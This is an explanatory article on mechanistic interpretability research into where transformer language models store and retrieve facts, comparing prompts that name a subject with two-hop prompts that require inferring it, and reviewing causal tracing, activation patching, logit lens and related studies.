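# Where language models recall facts: subjects named in the prompt and subjects the model must infer

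## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues. It trains on a very large body of text and picks up many facts from it. Factual recall is the process by which the model produces one of these facts. For example, given "The capital city of Spain is", a model continues with "Madrid". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside such models, want to know at which point in the computation the model recalls "Madrid".

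A prompt can also ask for the same fact indirectly. "The capital city of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship is" has the same answer but doesn't name Spain, so the model would first have to work out which country is meant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* that a model retrieves the capital from shallow layers, near the input, when the prompt names Spain, and from deep layers, near the output, when the prompt only implies it. If that is right, the network stores the fact in two places, and correcting it in the shallow layers may leave the deep layers unchanged.

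Researchers write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Spain, capital, Madrid). A prompt that needs one triplet is single-hop. The Picasso prompt is two-hop because it chains (Pablo Picasso, country of citizenship, Spain) to (Spain, capital, Madrid), and the object of the first fact is the subject of the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses 82,020 two-hop prompts built from Wikidata. It calls the entity named in the prompt the source entity and the unnamed one in the middle the bridge entity. The bridge entity is also called the implicit subject, as opposed to the named subject of a prompt that spells out "Spain". *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the source entity is the song and the implicit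 subject is Stevie Wonder.

A model can answer such a prompt correctly without inferring the implicit subject. If Picasso and Madrid appear together often enough in its training text, the model may go directly from one to the other. To exclude such shortcuts, Biran and colleagues removed prompts that a model still answered correctly without the source entity or the first relation. For example, deleting the first relation turns "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" into "The spouse of Imagine is".

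### Layers, attention and the residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and nearly all current language models use this architecture. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model used in many recall experiments, has 28 layers, and LLaMA 3 70B has 80. Whether a layer counts as deep therefore depends on the model, since layer 17 is past the middle of GPT-J but in the first quarter of LLaMA 3 70B.

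A model with L layers computes a grid of T × L vectors for a prompt of T tokens, and each finding about where recall happens concerns some region of that grid.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. The model computes a query vector at the position it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector at every position on which that one can draw. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and applies softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive weights adding up to one. The output is the sum of the values under those weights:

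Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. A layer runs several such operations side by side, called attention heads. The other part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP sublayer (older papers say "feed-forward layer"). It works on each position separately, with the same weights at every position and different weights in every layer.

Both parts add to the vector they receive and do not replace it. At any one position,

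h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where h_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is the output of attention and m_l the output of the MLP sublayer. In GPT-J both sublayers take h_(l−1) as their input, while in many other models the MLP takes h_(l−1) + a_l, but the sum has the same form. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. What a layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

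### What a position can draw on

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight is zero. In "The capital city of Spain is", the vectors at "capital" and "city" are therefore the same whatever country follows. Facts about Spain can first appear at "Spain", the last subject token, and then at "is", the last token, where the model predicts the answer.

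In two-hop prompts, word order determines when the model has read the full description of the subject it must infer. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before "Imagine", so the model has everything it needs to find John Lennon at that token. In "the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship", the description is complete only at "citizenship", though the model may already lean towards Spain at the last token of "Pablo Picasso" because it has read "the country where".

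Information also moves only upward through the layers, so the vector at layer l depends only on vectors from lower layers, at the same position and at earlier ones. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, point out that a transformer's depth limits how many successive transformations it can apply to its input. One of their tests used short programs of 100 statements that keep changing the values of three variables. A standard four-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy, because each change puts the new value one layer higher than the old one until no layers remain. Doubling the depth to eight layers raised accuracy to 47.4%. Their design, which lets early layers use the late-layer results of earlier tokens, reached 99.1%.

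The same limit applies to two-hop recall. Suppose that in a 28-layer model, "Spain" becomes available at the last token only after layer 18. If the weights that lead from Spain to Madrid are in layer 6, the model cannot use them, because layer 6 has already run at that position. Biran and colleagues offer this as a reason why models fail on two-hop prompts even though they answer both single-hop questions correctly. Unless a model uses a shortcut, it can succeed only if Spain becomes available before the layer that leads to Madrid, or if a later layer also stores the capital.

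A transformer can feed an inferred subject back into layer 1 only by writing it out. The model generates one token per run, and each new token joins the input of the next run, so a model that first writes "Picasso is a citizen of Spain" has turned the implicit subject into a named one. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical estimate of how large a transformer must be to answer without writing out such steps. For a prompt of k hops, it needs either an MLP sublayer whose width grows with the total number of facts, or vectors whose length grows roughly as the number of relations to the power k. If the steps are written out, a single layer and much shorter vectors are enough. In experiments on implicit subjects, the model therefore has to answer immediately after the prompt, without writing any intermediate steps.

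### The MLP sublayer as a key-value memory

Why look for facts in the MLP sublayers at all? They hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and their arithmetic resembles a lookup. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the sublayer, leaving out bias terms, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the incoming vector, each row of the matrix K is a key, each row of V is the value that belongs to it, and f is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The product of x with a key gives, after f, that memory's coefficient, and the output is the sum of all values, each multiplied by its coefficient. (These keys and values are fixed weights. Those of attention share the name, but the model computes them afresh for every prompt.)

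In an invented example of these steps, each vector has four entries, which stand for Spain, France, Madrid and Paris. The incoming vector is x = (1, 0, 0, 0), so it represents only "Spain". The sublayer has three memories.

| Memory | Key | x · key | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| France | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| Either country | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4) |

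The output is 1 × (0, 0, 2, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 0, 2) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4) = (0, 0, 2.2, 0.2). Adding it to the residual stream gives (1, 0, 2.2, 0.2). The entry for Spain is unchanged, and the entry for Madrid is now much larger than the entry for Paris. If the first entry had been zero because no earlier layer had identified Spain as the prompt's subject, all three coefficients would have been zero and the sublayer would have contributed nothing. This kind of lookup can therefore only happen in a layer that comes after the subject has been added to the vector.

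Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 memories per layer. They chose 160 keys at random and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in the same word, while in layers 10 to 16 they tended to concern meaning, such as passages about television shows. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases no single memory had the same top token as the layer's output. The formula is exact, but the study did not find one row per fact, and the patterns it found were patterns of text rather than triplets about named entities.

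The case for facts in particular rests on later studies that probed and edited knowledge in models. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews these studies and takes them as strong evidence that MLP sublayers are one place where models store facts. But in the small transformers of *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, the subject's vector carries a superposition of all the subject's attributes, and the MLP sublayer selects the one that matches the relation. In such a model, much of the stored information about Spain would already be in the vector for "Spain" before any layer has run.

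### Tools for reading and changing the vectors

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's methods into observational ones, which show what a model represents, and interventional ones, which show what it uses.

The logit lens, an observational method, was introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final step early, multiplying a vector h from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, softmax(W_U h), and listing the highest-ranked tokens. On GPT-2 the results often look like drafts of the prediction. After "model with 175", for example, some intermediate layers favour "million", although the model ends up predicting a comma. If "Spain" ranks high at some layer, information about Spain is present there, but this does not prove that the model uses it. A low rank proves even less, because the lens can miss information that is present.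 *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while a variant with a trained conversion for each layer did. This biases comparisons of shallow and deep layers, since a fact that early layers carry in a format the logit lens cannot read will seem to appear only in later ones.

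*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to interpret its internal vectors. The researcher records a vector from one prompt, runs the model on a second prompt such as "The capital of X is", replaces the vector at X with the recorded one, and lets the model continue. Using a second prompt that asks for a description, *Patchscopes* followed the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers as the model's descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. The method works in early layers where the logit lens mostly fails. But it shows what the model can get out of a vector, which can be more than the vector holds, because the layers that run after the insertion can add information. If "The capital of X is" yields "Madrid", the inserted vector may have contained only Spain, and the capital may have come from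 the weights of later layers.

Activation patching is the main interventional tool. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one vector replaced by its saved counterpart, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across layers and positions maps the places the output depends on. The map concerns only the difference between the two prompts, so finding where the model selects which attribute of the Colosseum to produce would require comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of".

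Patching vectors from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they suffice to restore the answer, while patching in the other direction tests whether the answer needs them. If two components can each produce the answer alone, disabling either one changes nothing, so an experimenter who runs only that test will miss both. This could happen in a model with both a shortcut and a genuine two-hop route. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, add that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether that site's effect would stay the same if another component changed. The difference can be small in practice. When they tested for it on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, the effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

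### Three meanings of "where"

"Where a model recalls a fact" can mean where it stores the fact, where the fact becomes readable, or where the fact begins to determine the output. Each location is a layer and a token position.

Where a fact is stored is a question about weights, which belong to a layer but not to a position, since an MLP sublayer applies the same weights at every token. Position here means the position of the vector the weights act on, such as the one at "Spain". A fact becomes readable at the first layer and position from which a logit lens or a Patchscope recovers "Madrid", and the two tools can give different locations. The fact determines the output at the layers and positions where a patch changes the model's answer. It can remain readable after it stops affecting the output. Once attention has copied "Madrid" from the position of "Spain" to the last token, overwriting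 the vector at "Spain" in a later layer may have no effect, even if a lens still recovers "Madrid" there as clearly as before.

There is evidence that these places differ in real models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a form of activation patching to locate 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then rewrote the facts by changing MLP weights in various layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in editing success. Adding where patching had located each fact raised this to 94.8%. A patching result is therefore poor evidence about which weights one must change to edit a fact, and a claim about where the fact is stored needs its own evidence.

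Zhang and colleagues contrast shallow layers at the subject's own token with deep layers at the last token, so layer and position change together. An experiment limited to the subject token in one kind of prompt and the last token in the other cannot separate the effect of layer from the effect of position.

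## Interventions on prompts that name the subject

The view that models look up facts in shallow layers comes largely from experiments published between 2022 and 2024. The researchers used prompts that name the subject, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and changed or blocked parts of the computation to see which ones the answer depends on. They also found that much deeper layers are important at the last token, a result that summaries of this work often leave out.

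### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers (numbered 0 to 47), using 1,000 factual statements that the model completes correctly. Each statement goes through the model in three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenter saves every internal vector. Over the 1,000 statements, the model gives the correct next token (here "Seattle") an average probability of 27.0%.
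2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell which subject the prompt names. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The average probability of the correct token drops to 8.5%.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the noise again, but at one chosen token and layer puts back the vector from the clean run. The later layers then continue without further interference.

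The indirect effect of the vector h at token i and layer l is the probability that this restoration wins back:

IE(i, l) = P(correct | noised subject, clean h at i, l) − P(correct | noised subject)

The clean and corrupted runs differed by 18.6 percentage points on average, so an indirect effect of that size would mean a full recovery.

Two regions stand out in the map of indirect effects over all tokens and layers. The first, which Meng and colleagues call the early site, is at the last token of the subject, and its effect peaks at layer 15. The second, the late site, is at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers.

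To separate the effects of MLP and attention sublayers, they also restored the outputs of each kind alone. Restoring a single sublayer's output had almost no effect, which suggested that the information builds up over several layers, so they restored the outputs from ten neighbouring layers at a time. The table gives the layer at the centre of each group.

| Restored from the clean run | Position | Peak layer (of 48) | Gain in probability |
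|---|---|---|---|
| One whole vector | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token | 32 | 8.0 points |

Attention outputs at the last subject token gained only 1.6 points. The MLP sublayers therefore have the larger effect at that token, while attention has the larger effect at the end of the prompt. The effect of attention there is at least as large as that of the MLP sublayers at the last subject token.

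Meng and colleagues considered the late site unsurprising, since the vector just before the prediction has to contain the answer. That explains the last few layers well, but it explains layer 32 less well because 15 more layers run after it. Attention at that depth may be copying an already retrieved "Seattle" from the subject's position, as they assumed, or it may be converting a description of the Space Needle into "Seattle" as it moves the information. Causal tracing can't distinguish these possibilities, because restoring the attention output would bring back the answer in both cases.

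Meng and colleagues also tested why restoring a vector at the early site helps. A vector restored at layer 5, for example, could already contain the fact, or it could only provide the input that later MLP sublayers use to retrieve it. They restored vectors at the last subject token while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead caused no such change. The MLP sublayers between the lowest and higher layers therefore add information to the subject's vector that is necessary for the answer. This is better evidence for a lookup at the subject than the location of the peak.

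From these results Meng and colleagues proposed that each MLP sublayer in the middle of the network takes in a vector that identifies the subject and adds remembered properties of it, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the last token. They conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well, and went on to rewrite facts in the weights of a single layer. (As Hase and colleagues later showed, tracing says little about which layer is best to edit.)

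Layers 15 to 17 are about a third of the way up GPT-2 XL, and the paper calls them middle layers. The same two sites appeared in GPT-J (28 layers), GPT-NeoX (44 layers) and two smaller versions of GPT-2, although the locations of the peaks varied between models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers also mattered more at the last subject token.

There are also exceptions to the averages. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player", and its recall of where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered did not depend on "Electric". In these cases, the model seems to recall the fact from the informative part of the name before processing the rest.

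### Three stages: enrichment, relation transfer and extraction

Causal tracing finds vectors that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show when information moves between tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this movement in the 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly answered queries per model.

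Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They used the same kind of mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones, and applied it to nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer can still reach the last token through the next.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and did so in earlier layers. The last token thus receives the relation first and the subject later. Some of the drop occurs because these models rely heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%, but the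 effect of blocking the relation still peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject.

To find out what the subject's vector contains by the time the last token reads it, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last subject token. They took the 50 highest-ranked tokens at each layer and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share approached 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for GPT-2 and 11.5% for GPT-J in the average of the subject's input vectors. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens in GPT-J included "Jr", "Archives" and "ice" at layer 13, and by layer 17 the list began with "hockey" and "NHL".

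They then set the outputs of ten consecutive sublayers at the last subject token to zero and read the vector again at layer 40 of GPT-2. The share of related tokens fell by about 88% without the early MLP sublayers and by less than 30% without attention. This result is more convincing than the rise across layers because every reading comes from the same layer, whereas part of that rise could come from the logit lens's weakness in early layers.

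The last step is to select one attribute out of many. At each layer, Geva and colleagues decoded what attention adds to the last token and checked whether the top-ranked token was the model's eventual answer. It was, in at least one layer, for 68.2% of the queries in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. For the MLP sublayers at the last token, the rates were 31.3% and 41%. In GPT-2, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector when attention brought it to the top, so attention was doing more than copying the subject's top-ranked token.

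The resulting account of recall has three stages:

- **Enrichment.** MLP sublayers in the early and middle layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token.
- **Relation transfer.** Attention carries the relation to the last token, before the information about the subject arrives there.
- **Extraction.** Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to fetch the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

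The boundaries between these stages are gradual. A separate analysis, based on how sensitive the answer is to each vector, found that the relation's tokens influenced the answer in the first few layers. The subject's tokens stayed influential until about two thirds of the way up (layer 32 of 48 in GPT-2 and roughly layer 19 of 28 in GPT-J). Using a different method, Meng and colleagues had also found the peak of attention at the last token at layer 32.

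To test whether extraction needs enrichment, Geva and colleagues replaced the subject vectors that the attention sublayers read with vectors from much earlier layers. Extraction then succeeded up to 50% less often. Replacing the vectors at the other tokens with early ones reduced extraction less, so the relation seems to be usable from very early layers.

One of their findings counts against the idea that only shallow layers hold facts. An attention head's weights can map one token to another. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, at least one head's weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. One head in layer 36 of GPT-2, for example, links "Korean" with "Seoul" and "Norwegian" with "Oslo". In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The test is approximate because it applies the weights to plain token vectors,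 not the enriched ones the head receives. Still, it suggests that part of the knowledge needed to answer "Seoul" is stored in the upper half of the network, even when the prompt names the country.

### How simple is the extraction?

If the vector for "Spain" already contains "Madrid" by the middle layers, the rest of the computation could be quite simple. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this by replacing it with a single linear map for each relation:

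o ≈ β W s + b

Here s is the vector at the last subject token in some intermediate layer, and o is the final vector at the last token, from which the model predicts the answer. To obtain W, they took eight example subjects, computed how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly (the Jacobian), and averaged the eight matrices. The vector b is the average, over the same examples, of o minus the Jacobian times s. Because W underestimated the size of the changes, they multiplied it by a constant β (2.25 for GPT-J).

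Hernandez and colleagues tried this on 47 relations and counted how often the map and the full model gave the same first token for new subjects. In GPT-J, the two agreed on over 60% of subjects for almost half the relations. Agreement was about 84% for the capitals of countries but below 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J could name 69 of the executives when prompted. The map failed most often when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many such names for a model to encode them linearly in one layer.

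A good fit could be a coincidence, so the researchers also used the map in reverse to calculate the change to the vector for Miles Davis that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". When they inserted the changed vector into the model, it continued with "guitar". Across the 47 relations, such changes produced the intended answer 81% of the time on average.

How well the map worked depended heavily on the layer from which they took s. For the sports that athletes play, it worked well with vectors from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J's 28, but abruptly stopped working with vectors from later layers. When they removed the words that state the relation, so that the sport directly followed the athlete's name, the map kept improving in later layers. They infer that the upper layers at the subject's token drop facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. On this reading, the subject's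 vector is a good source of facts only in a limited range of layers, ending roughly where Geva and colleagues saw the subject's influence fade.

The matrix W approximates everything GPT-J computes after layer 7, including all the later MLP sublayers. A good fit shows that these computations are close to linear, but they may still add facts, so it doesn't establish that GPT-J has recalled the sport by layer 7. The early layers do contribute something essential, since the same method worked poorly when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the subject's input vector.

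The maps can also recover a fact from the subject's token when something else in the prompt leads the model to give a different answer. In one experiment, the prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The map for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54%.

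### The attempt to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

All of these experiments treat an MLP sublayer as a unit. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to explain how individual neurons, each a single memory in the key-value picture, turn a name into a fact. They studied one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, and reduced the lookup to five MLP sublayers from a pretrained model. By themselves, these sublayers produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

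They could not explain how those five sublayers recall an athlete's sport. They ruled out some simple hypotheses, but judged that they had mostly failed at their more ambitious aim of understanding facts in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons and each neuron takes part in many of them. The evidence on location still stands, because the five sublayers did recall the sport. But nobody has found where in those sublayers any one athlete's sport is stored, so "the fact is stored in these layers" means only that these layers together can produce it.

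Later work has kept the outline. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) presents it as the working picture of recall, using the example of "Michael Jordan plays". Attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", MLP sublayers there recognize the full name and add facts such as "basketball", and attention in a later layer moves this information to the last token. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) starts from the same stages but finds that several different sets of layers can carry out the enrichment for one fact.

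The evidence for the division of labour between the sublayers is less consistent. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), a comparison of model families, confirmed the role of early MLP sublayers in GPT-type models but found that recall depends more on attention in models based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Most of the original tracing was on GPT-type models, so the claim that facts are stored in early MLP sublayers may be partly specific to that family.

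### Several contributions at the last token

In the three-stage account, attention picks the right attribute from the subject's vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the model produces the answer by combining several contributions, most of which would not be enough alone. They studied the 32-layer model Pythia-2.8b on 106 prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations.

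Because the residual stream is a sum, they could multiply the output of each attention head or MLP sublayer by the unembedding matrix separately and, apart from a rescaling step, read off how much it adds to the logit of each token. They also split each head's output into a part that comes from the subject's tokens and a part that comes from the relation's. They found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

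- **Subject heads** read mainly from the subject and promote its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. One of them promotes "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- **Relation heads** read mainly from the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a whole range of countries, regardless of the subject.
- **Mixed heads** read from both. They promote many answers of the right kind and favour the correct one.
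- **MLP sublayers** also promote answers of the right kind, but without favouring the correct one.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" then gets a total of 4 and the other candidates get 2 each, although neither group of heads raised "Italy" above all the others. The real model's output shows signs of this kind of addition. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", its three highest-ranked tokens were "France", "Belgium" (which fits only the relation) and "Paris" (which fits only the subject).

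Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct token's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP sublayers 30%, not counting several components that work against the answer. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the output and measured the increase in the model's loss (its prediction error). For capital cities, loss rose by 67% without the subject heads, 91% without the mixed heads, 206% without the relation heads and 223% without the MLP sublayers. No group was dispensable, though these figures are rough because other components tend to compensate for one that has been removed.

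The heads that the paper discusses by name are in layers 13, 17 and 22 of 32, so important computation continues at the last token well after the early layers. But relation heads and MLP sublayers, which together supply 54% of the logit, raise "Spain" along with "Italy". They narrow the answer to a country but carry no information specific to the Colosseum. That information comes through heads that read the subject's enriched vector or relation tokens to which information about the subject has already spread. The study is therefore strong evidence that deep layers help produce the answer, but much weaker evidence that they store the individual fact.

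Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with one model, Pythia-2.8b, and a small set of prompts, which limits how far the result generalizes. They also describe the boundaries between the types of head as somewhat arbitrary. They found the same types in shorter checks on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models than in Pythia-2.8b.

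### When the relation follows the subject

Word order matters for single-hop prompts too. In "The mother of Mozart is", the model could select "Maria" at the token "Mozart". In "Mozart's mother is", "mother" comes after "Mozart", so the model can't select "Maria" over "Leopold", Mozart's father, until a later token.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, used prompts of the second kind. They analysed single-hop recall on 889 queries in Llama2-7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. They split the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers into small units, which they call neurons in both cases, and scored each neuron by how much its output raises the log probability of the answer. Because neurons in shallow layers rarely promote the answer directly, Yu and colleagues scored the shallow MLP neurons by how strongly these neurons activate the 300 most important attention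 neurons.

The high scores fell into four stages. The first two, which match the enrichment and extraction of Geva and colleagues, take place at the subject's position, where MLP neurons add features of Mozart and attention neurons process them. According to Yu and colleagues, the knowledge behind these stages is in layers 7 to 20. The last two stages are similar but take place at the relation's tokens and the last token, with the knowledge in layers 20 to 31. MLP neurons combine the features of Mozart with "mother", and attention and MLP neurons together produce "Maria". The same four stages appeared in a second set of single-hop queries.

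As a check, Yu and colleagues compared the logit of the correct answer with that of a competing one, such as "Maria" with "Leopold". At the subject's token, the difference was small in every layer. This was to be expected, because the vector there is the same for both questions and so cannot systematically favour the right answer to each. At the relation's tokens and the last token, the difference began to rise sharply around layers 19 and 20, which shows that Llama2-7B selects the answer in its upper layers when the prompt names the subject.

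It is harder to say whether that choice is a new lookup. It could be extraction as Geva and colleagues describe it, where the subject's vector already contains both names and the relation selects one. Yu and colleagues go further and claim that the deep layers store the knowledge that Mozart's features together with "mother" lead to "Maria". They cite deep MLP neurons that raise the answer's probability as evidence, but scores of this kind are observational, so they don't show that the model would fail to give the answer without those neurons. When Yu and colleagues used activation patching on the same queries, the subject's token and the last token stood out more clearly, and the relation's tokens mattered less.

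Their reading is also hard to reconcile with the results of Chughtai and colleagues, who found no preference for the correct answer in the MLP sublayers at the last token. The choice of facts may explain part of the difference. Chughtai and colleagues mostly used answers from small categories, such as sports and countries, while the comparison of "Maria" with "Leopold" used relations between people. The linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues also did worst on names of people, as one would expect if the model still has much to compute after the subject's token.

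Geva and colleagues had also sorted their queries by word order. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, information about the subject reached the last token in the same range of layers whether the relation came before or after the subject. When the relation came first, blocking the relation did more damage across more layers, but they attribute this to the models' reliance on the first token of the prompt. Placing the relation after the subject therefore doesn't seem to delay the reading of the subject, but it does mean that the model must select the attribute at a token after the subject. A comparison between "Spain" and a description of Spain needs the same word order in both prompts, because otherwise a difference in depth could come from the order rather than the need to infer the subject.

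## How many layers a named subject needs, and when it takes effect

The early experiments restored or blocked groups of five to ten neighbouring layers at a time. They show roughly where in the network a named subject matters, but not how many layers the model needs to process it. They also don't show what happens between the layers that enrich the subject's vector and the much later layers where the answer appears at the last token. Studies from 2026 measured both in newer models. In most cases, a handful of early layers did all the processing needed at the subject's own tokens, but the subject began to determine the answer only in the upper half of the network.

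### The layers a subject has to pass through

Hochman and colleagues searched for the layers that must process the subject's tokens before a model can answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. They gave each model 2,000 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, and used only prompts that the model answers correctly with a single token. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the answer is "German".

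The search relies on two forms of activation patching, called "lock" and "isolate".

To lock a layer, the experimenter takes the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after that layer and uses them in place of the ones later layers would compute there. The other tokens still go through every layer, but in the later layers they attend to the frozen vectors at "Angela Merkel". If the model still answers "German", the subject's tokens needed no processing beyond the locked layer.

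Isolating a set of layers tests whether the model needs the others. The experimenter also runs "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", where the answer is "English". In the Merkel prompt, each chosen layer receives the output of the previous chosen layer, while the layers in between receive the vectors for Bill Gates. The layers in between can only pass wrong information about the subject to the rest of the prompt. If the model answers "German" anyway, it did not need them to process Merkel.

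For this prompt, the search went as follows:

1. Locking showed that the vectors for Merkel were sufficient after layer 9. When the experimenters locked a layer too early, the model gave a generic continuation such as "The".
2. The search then looked for the highest layer that could take the subject's input vectors directly. When layer 5 received them, the model answered "English". When layer 4 received them, it answered "German", so layer 4 became the first step.
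3. From the output of layer 4, the search again looked for the longest possible jump, which led to layer 8.

The procedure repeats until locking the latest step gives the right answer. Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal attribute path, meaning that the model no longer gives the right answer if any one layer is removed from the path, though a different, shorter path may exist. They also ran the search again without requiring the path to end by the layer that locking had identified, which produced the alternative paths in the table.

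| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean layer after which the subject is sufficient | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean path length, counting the input vectors as a step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

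On average, the subject's tokens are ready after about 14% of the layers in Llama and 22% in Qwen, although some prompts need 15 or even 20 layers. This is earlier than the peak Meng and colleagues found about a third of the way up GPT-2 XL. The two measures differ because causal tracing finds the vector that restores the answer best, while locking finds the earliest one that is good enough.

Nearly all paths contain several layers, so the model does not look up Merkel's mother tongue in a single layer. Hochman and colleagues also emphasize that the paths skip layers. That describes Qwen well, but two thirds of the paths in Llama use every layer up to where they end.

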